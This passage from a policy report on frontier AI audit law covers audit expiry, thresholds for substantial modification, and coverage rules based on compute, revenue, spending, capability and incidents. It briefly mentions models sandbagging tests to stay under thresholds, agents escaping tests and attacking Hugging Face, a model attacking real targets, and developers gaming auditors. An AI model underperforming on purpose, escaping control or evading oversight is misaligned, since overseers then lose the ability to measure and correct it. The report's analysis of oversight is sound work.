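| Only named employees can copy the weights | A new storage system or a change in who controls access |
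| Managers follow the safety framework when they approve releases | A new approval process, or one year |

If Marlow gave the chatbot a tool for running code, only the conclusion about cyberattacks would lapse. The auditor could retest that ability without repeating the interviews or the inspection of the storage system. Most updates would affect only a small part of the report, so frequent re-examination is affordable.

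An audit's conclusion can also become outdated even if Marlow has changed nothing. If someone posts a method for getting past the filter, the chatbot becomes more dangerous. The law would therefore need to require a new audit after certain events outside the company, such as a published attack or an accident with a rival's similar model.

Lawmakers would have to decide what happens once an audit's conclusion lapses. If Marlow could keep selling the chatbot indefinitely, the lapse would only warn people who read the audit carefully. But if Marlow had to withdraw the chatbot immediately, it might avoid useful security updates for fear of triggering the rule. A compromise would give the auditor 30 days to test the altered system while sales continue, but require Marlow to suspend the new feature if it concerned weapons or cyberattacks. Emergency repairs could go ahead immediately and be checked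 afterwards.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, in depth at set times. Auditors would also review new releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor the product continuously for changes. For example, Marlow's auditor might send the live chatbot the same few hundred questions every night and investigate if the chatbot suddenly refused fewer of the dangerous ones.

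Such monitoring is cheap, but it finds only the problems its questions cover. Marlow could also recognise the auditor's account and give it a safer version of the chatbot, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less in the laboratory. The auditor could make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts, changing the questions, and comparing the results with Marlow's internal records of which version served each request.

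### How large a change needs a new audit?

The FRONTIER Act would require a new public report, though not a new audit, when a developer releases a model with a "substantial modification". The bill defines this as a significant change to the model's deployment that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are adding a feature, letting customers train the model further and releasing weights. The definition is partly circular, because a developer would have to know whether a change needs an assessment to tell whether the change is substantial. The under secretary of commerce for AI security would have 180 days after the bill became law to write clearer criteria.

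Those criteria could rely on what the change allows the system to do. The following division is one possibility:

| Change to Marlow's chatbot | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Corrected spelling in the menus | Marlow records it |
| Slightly better answers after further training | Marlow repeats its safety tests, and the auditor checks a sample |
| Ability to run code, browse the web or control other software | New audit of the affected risks before the change reaches the public |
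| Publication of the weights | New audit of the model without its filters, before publication |
| A clear rise in a dangerous ability, or a serious incident | New audit of the model and of the safeguards that should have controlled it |

A numerical limit needs a fixed starting point. Suppose the law requires a new audit when a model's score on a virology test rises by more than five percentage points. If Marlow released monthly updates that each gained two points, and compared each one only with the previous update, the score could rise 24 points in a year without triggering an audit. If Marlow had to compare each update with the last audited version, the third update would trigger one.

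A model can also become cheaper or faster without much change in its test scores. Artificial Analysis found that Neon scored only one point higher than Carbon on its general index, but cost about 17 per cent less per task at standard prices and took about 40 per cent less time. A criminal with a fixed budget could therefore make about 20 per cent more attempts with Neon. That increase may not justify a new audit, but a model with the same score at a hundredth of the price might, because an attack that was too expensive to repeat could become routine.

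The developer will usually be the first to decide whether a change is large enough, since nobody else sees every update. Kwon and Casper criticise the European rules for general-purpose models because they let the provider judge whether its model's capabilities have changed materially. A law could require the developer to log all changes, including those to internal models, and let the auditor test a random sample of those it classed as minor. Under such a law, Marlow would run a real risk of being caught if it had recorded a new hacking tool as a correction to the menus.

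## Which developers and systems should the duty cover?

Audits can't catch problems at a company the law doesn't cover, however well they are timed. Legislators usually decide which companies to cover by setting a threshold for something measurable, such as revenue. That measure stands in for the danger they care about, which nobody can measure directly.

Brundage and colleagues distinguish "false positives", where a company that poses little risk has to pay for a burdensome audit, from "false negatives", where a dangerous company escapes auditing or gets too light an audit. Lowering a threshold causes more false positives, and raising it causes more false negatives. Legislators can reduce both only by basing the threshold on a measure that tracks risk more closely.

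### Four companies and nine rules

The four companies below are invented. In tests, the AI models of the first three can break into a typical corporate network.

| | Revenue | Spending on AI, past three years | Largest training run (operations) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | $80 billion last year | $60 billion | 5 × 10^26 | A chatbot with 300 million monthly users |
| Start-up | $60 million last year, $90 million over three years | $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion last year | 2 × 10^26 | A research agent with 20,000 users, which recently escaped from a test |
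| Small firm | $5 million last year | $8 million | 10^24 | A coding agent that learned from a larger model's answers, with weights anyone can download |
| Bank | $40 billion last year | $1.2 billion | 10^19 | A program that scores loan applicants |

The next table applies nine rules to them. Some are in force, some are in the FRONTIER Act, and others are only possibilities.

| Who is covered | Incumbent | Start-up | Small firm | Bank |
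|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 operations (EU presumption of systemic risk) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue (Illinois audit) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Above 10^26 operations, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months (FRONTIER Act, compliance audit) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Above 10^26 operations, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months (FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment) | Yes | No | No | No |
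| Over $1 billion a year spent on general-purpose AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A model that can break into a corporate network | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| At least 45 million monthly users (the EU's figure for large platforms) | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI used to decide who gets a loan (an EU high-risk use) | No | No | No | Yes |
| A serious incident in the past year | No | Yes | No | No |

None of these rules covers all four companies, because only the capability rule covers the small firm and only the rule on lending covers the bank.

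### The case for counting training compute

Engineers can estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from:

*training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of word fragments*

Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion word fragments requires about 10^26 operations. That would take 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips roughly three months at 40 per cent of their top speed.

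The figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made developers report such models to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept the number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as substantially harmonised. The EU's lower figure of 10^25 creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a developer can contest.

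The governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the main case for compute thresholds in 2024. More training compute generally produces a more capable model, developers can estimate the amount before training starts, and outsiders could in principle check it against data-centre records. Caputo (2025) adds that regulators could roughly predict a model's abilities from its training compute, and so prepare for them. But Heim and Koessler recommend using compute only as a first filter, because they think it is too crude to determine which safeguards a model needs.

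Compute thresholds also exempt most companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year. That frequency looks out of date now that Google has released four models in seven weeks, although several of them may have come from one large training run.

The number of covered models is likely to grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will have used more than 10^25 operations in training, and between 45 and 148 will have used more than 10^26. The true numbers could be higher because the forecast relies on an incomplete database of notable models.

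### What should count as training?

A company near the threshold has to know which computation counts toward it. The Illinois General Assembly counted the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training with rewards) or other material modification. The FRONTIER Act does nearly the same. Counting later training closes one loophole, because developers now do much more of their training after the first run.

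Another open question is whether the total should include the computation a company uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat a run that failed halfway (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). Suppose the imaginary company Marlow spends 7 × 10^25 operations on its main training run, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 3 × 10^25 on generating training data. Its total is 9 × 10^25 without the artificial data and 1.2 × 10^26 with it. Marlow would prefer to exclude the artificial data, because that keeps its total below the American threshold.

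Outsiders would have trouble disputing Marlow's sum. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that neither the EU's AI Act nor Biden's order set up an independent technical way to verify reported compute or confirm that a company had disclosed every relevant run. An auditor with access to the records could check, but a company that says it is below the threshold doesn't have to hire one. New York's employers similarly escaped bias audits by deciding for themselves that the law didn't cover them.

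### Cheaper training and longer thinking

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute thresholds are short-sighted because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Two trends support her argument.

Better methods let developers reach the same ability with less computation, while the largest companies keep using more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest training run in three years will use 64 times as much computation as today's. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year over the same period, a developer could then match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with 1.25 × 10^25.

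By then, the 10^26 threshold would cover many models far behind the frontier and miss new models as capable as those legislators originally wanted to cover. Raising the threshold would exclude some of the weaker models but miss more of the capable ones, and lowering it would do the opposite.

Some developers save even more computation by "distillation", in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. The small firm in the table did this, so its model reached a dangerous level of hacking ability with a hundredth of the computation needed for the American laws to apply. The definitions in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act count later training of "a preceding foundation model", but they don't clearly count the computation used to train a different model that supplied the answers.

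The other trend is that models can now do better by using more computation after training, when they answer questions. They can reason for longer or try a problem many times. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations in training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that uses more computation when answering.

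A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a small model breaks into a network in 2 per cent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

*1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%*

An attacker who can pay for 100 attempts therefore has a rather dangerous tool, even though the model's training compute hasn't changed. Repeated attempts work especially well for hacking, because the attacker can easily tell which one succeeded. By contrast, someone who collected 100 recipes for a pathogen would still have to work out which one was right.

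Ansari found that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary code all left out computation during use. A law could hardly add this computation to the training total, because the developer can't know in advance how long customers will choose to run a model. It would make more sense to test the model with as much computation as a serious attacker could buy.

### Revenue and spending

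A revenue threshold mainly protects companies that can't afford an audit. It is also easy to check, because large companies already keep audited accounts. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois places most of the act's obligations on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a rich parent company can't avoid these obligations by putting its AI work into a small subsidiary.

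However, revenue is a poor measure of danger. The invented start-up trained a model above the compute threshold, gave it to thousands of users and let it escape from a test, but it earned too little last year to need an Illinois audit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at Governor Newsom's request, generally advises against thresholds based on ordinary company characteristics. A small company can build an influential model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek did, while a huge company in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. A threshold based on revenue alone would therefore cover the bank before the start-up.

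The FRONTIER Act would reach more start-ups because it lowers the revenue threshold and adds one for AI spending. The spending total covers developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing and evaluating AI over the previous 36 months, and is recalculated every month. Heavy spending is a good sign that a company can afford an audit, even if it has little revenue. Ripon Advance quotes Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the bill, as saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way".

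But the bill still requires compliance audits only for developers with more than $50 million in revenue. If the start-up had earned $40 million over three years instead of $90 million, it would not need an audit, although its model and spending would be the same. A company that raised billions, used its best model only internally and sold almost nothing would also be exempt. Legislators could fix this by dropping the revenue requirement for any developer that has spent $1 billion on AI.

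### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to focus on companies at the frontier. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They estimated in 2025 that five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems.

Some advocates of regulating AI developers rather than individual systems compare AI companies with banks, not drug makers. Unlike a tablet, a safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank that runs it fails, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. The safety of an AI service also depends on what its developer does every day, such as watching for attacks and deciding which employees can access the model's weights.

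Some dangers don't come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the software that monitors other models. Marlow might have one model that plans well but knows little biology, and a weaker one trained on dangerous biological data. Neither model might justify an audit on its own, but together they could help someone make a weapon. An auditor who examined the whole company would be more likely to notice this.

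A company-based rule also avoids some arguments about definitions. If the law requires a report on every new model, lawyers will disagree about whether an updated chatbot is new. They would have less to dispute if each company instead had to report every few months and whenever it made a decision that could greatly increase the danger. Officials would also have to change the threshold less often, because companies' budgets change more slowly than their technology.

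Companies might try to split their spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such tricks would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms.

They accept that dangerous abilities may spread to many smaller developers behind the frontier, and admit that they have no very good idea how the law should deal with those developers. A spending threshold can identify the companies that need thorough, regular audits, but legislators can't assume that every company below it is safe. As training gets cheaper, a growing number of dangerous models will come from companies that spend less than $1 billion.

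Illinois and the FRONTIER Act already combine the two approaches by covering only large companies that have trained a large model. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a combined rule a sensible intermediate step, but a company that meets the spending requirement can still avoid the duty by staying under the compute threshold.

### Testing for dangerous abilities

The most direct threshold is based on what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already define capability levels that trigger stronger security and limits on release. A law could similarly require an audit of any model that can break into a well-defended network. This would cover the small firm however little it had spent on training.

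If the law covers models based on their abilities, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies, and the result may come too late. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out that a developer can estimate compute before training but can measure abilities only afterwards. By then, the developer can no longer take any precautions the law requires with training data.

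Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious objection, which is that a company has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings it under regulation. Marlow could give its model only a few easy hacking tasks and report that it had found nothing alarming. Models that recognise tests could also stay below the threshold by underperforming. These problems are much smaller if officials choose the tests and an outsider runs them.

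Lawmakers could instead compare each model with its rivals. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of tests. The Frontier Model Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been widely available for at least 12 months. Under either definition, lawmakers would not need to set a new figure each time technology improves.

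These definitions depend on the pace of progress, though. If progress stopped for two years, no new model would outperform the older ones, so the Forum's definition would soon cover nothing new, while Brundage and colleagues' definition would cover almost everyone who had caught up. If progress were very fast, a model could fall more than a year behind and still be as dangerous as when it was released. A model that is good at designing proteins but poor at everything else could fall outside both definitions, because they use general tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest adding separate thresholds for specific dangers.

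### Users, uses and past incidents

The number of users indicates how many people a fault could affect. The EU can consider this number when deciding whether a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and its criteria include a figure of 10,000 registered business users. User numbers are a suitable measure for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to catastrophes, because one skilled attacker can be enough to cause one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was available only by invitation when AISI found it attacking real targets. Nobody can reliably count the users of downloadable models, because people run them on their own computers.

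A rule based on use covers systems that make important decisions about people, however small the program. The bank's program used a millionth of the computation set as the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, yet a fault in it could deny thousands of people a mortgage. The bank needs an audit of whether the program treats applicants fairly, not whether it could escape human control.

Use-based rules can spread much further than intended. In 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that covered any AI decision that materially affected access to services or jobs. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a small business might have needed a written impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad. A narrower rule could cover only systems that rank, reject or price applicants. Even then, a bank using a general-purpose model could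 do little about a deceptive tendency that the developer had trained into it, so rules on use can't replace audits of the developer.

A serious incident is much better evidence for officials than a company's size, but it comes only after something has gone wrong. How the law defines an incident also matters. In Illinois, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control over a frontier model. The escape of OpenAI's agents and their attack on Hugging Face would probably qualify under the FRONTIER Act, but might not in Illinois, because nobody was hurt.

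If every incident report led to an expensive audit, companies would have a reason to report fewer incidents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with harmful drug reactions, and that American aviation officials offer confidentiality and limited immunity to encourage reports. An AI law could require a short, focused audit when a company promptly reports an incident, and a full audit when it hides one.

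### Small firms and downloadable models

The lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe costs at least $300,000, which is 6 per cent of the small firm's yearly revenue and about 0.0004 per cent of the incumbent's. They warn that start-ups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on launching products. Exempting small firms would protect competition, but a complete exemption would leave out the only company in the table that no rule based on compute, revenue or spending can cover.

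The number of employees would be an especially poor basis for an exemption. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional business measures such as headcount. It would be better to reduce a small firm's audit costs while still requiring audits of dangerous models. If a small firm's model had a dangerous ability, the government could pay for the audit or limit the audit to that ability.

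Some laws also treat models with openly published weights differently. The EU, for example, exempts them from certain transparency duties unless they pose systemic risks. The exemption is reasonable for a harmless open model, because outsiders can examine it without the developer's permission and open developers have tended to disclose more about how they build their models. But a dangerous open model needs at least as much scrutiny as a closed one, because nobody can recall it once its weights are published.

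Downloadable models also make it unclear who counts as the developer. Suppose the bank downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, and fine-tunes it to answer customers' letters. Illinois counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning when it measures the computation used to train a model. On a broad reading, the bank has trained a frontier model, and with $40 billion in revenue it would have to hire an auditor every year. The FRONTIER Act's similar wording could have the same effect, because the bank also meets that bill's thresholds for revenue and spending.

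Legislators probably did not intend this. They could state that a company which modifies someone else's model becomes its developer only if it adds a lot of computation, removes safeguards or gives the model a dangerous new ability.

### Who can change the figures?

Any fixed threshold will need revision. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary of commerce for AI security raise its thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The under secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Rep. Trahan's office says the purpose is to reach the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk.

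The one-way rule prevents an official from extending the law to more companies without asking Congress. It also prevents the duty from spreading to ordinary businesses as computing gets cheaper. But the bill tells the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms, which are often a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations could design a pathogen, the under secretary could not lower the threshold to cover its developer. Congress would have to amend the law, and the bill's override would prevent Illinois from covering the developer with a new audit duty of its own.

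Illinois officials can't raise or lower their state's thresholds. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency will recommend updates to the act every year, but only legislators can adopt them.

The EU's rules are more flexible. The regulator can consider a model's size, training data, test results and market reach as well as compute. A scientific panel can also issue an alert about a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. This lets officials deal with the small firm, but it makes the law less predictable for companies. The FRONTIER Act could adopt part of this approach by letting the under secretary add a developer below the thresholds, provided a published test had shown a specific danger and the developer could appeal.

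### A cheap filter, then tests

Legislators can apply the duty only to companies that meet every threshold, as in Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, or to any company that meets at least one. Each added threshold reduces the number of companies covered under the first method and increases it under the second. The first method is better suited to duties that are expensive to comply with, and the second to cheap ones.

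A law could therefore start with a broad filter that is easy to apply, then use tests to decide how thorough each audit should be. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly concludes that training compute may work best as an initial screen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that officials can use capability tests to adjust the compute threshold over time. If models just below the threshold regularly proved dangerous, it would be too high.

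One possible version has these steps:

| Situation | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^25 operations, spending above $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI, or a model distilled from one above 10^25 | The developer registers, and an outsider runs a short set of standard tests |
| No dangerous ability found, and spending below $1 billion a year | No audit until a major change |
| One dangerous ability found | An audit of that danger and the safeguards against it, with public money for small firms |
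| Several dangerous abilities found, or spending above $1 billion a year | A yearly compliance audit and an adequacy assessment of the whole company |

The developers that spend the most would need a full audit even if their models did well in the tests. A short test is too easy for a model to recognise or for a company to prepare for, and it doesn't measure the risks from stolen passwords or internal use. The incumbent and the start-up would both get the full audit, while the small firm would get a narrow audit of its model's hacking ability. The bank would not be covered, but lending rules could require a separate audit of its program.

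The filter would save a great deal of money. If 306 models crossed 10^25 operations, the top of the forecast range for the end of 2028, giving each one a $1 million audit would cost $306 million. If every model instead took standard tests costing $20,000, and 30 then needed the larger audit, the total would be about $36 million. The filter would also leave scarce auditors with far fewer models to examine in depth.

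Some companies would still end up in the wrong group. A video generator might use an enormous amount of computation without being able to help anyone hack or make a weapon. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions in such cases. The regulators would have to publish their reasons, because otherwise a company with political connections might get an exemption that its rivals could not.

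The small firm is harder to deal with, because it might never register. Officials may not know the firm exists until it publishes its model, and the firm could deny that the model learned from a larger one. Officials could then download the weights and run the standard tests without the firm's cooperation. Hospitals and software companies would then know which attacks to prepare for, but the tests would come too late to keep the model from spreading.
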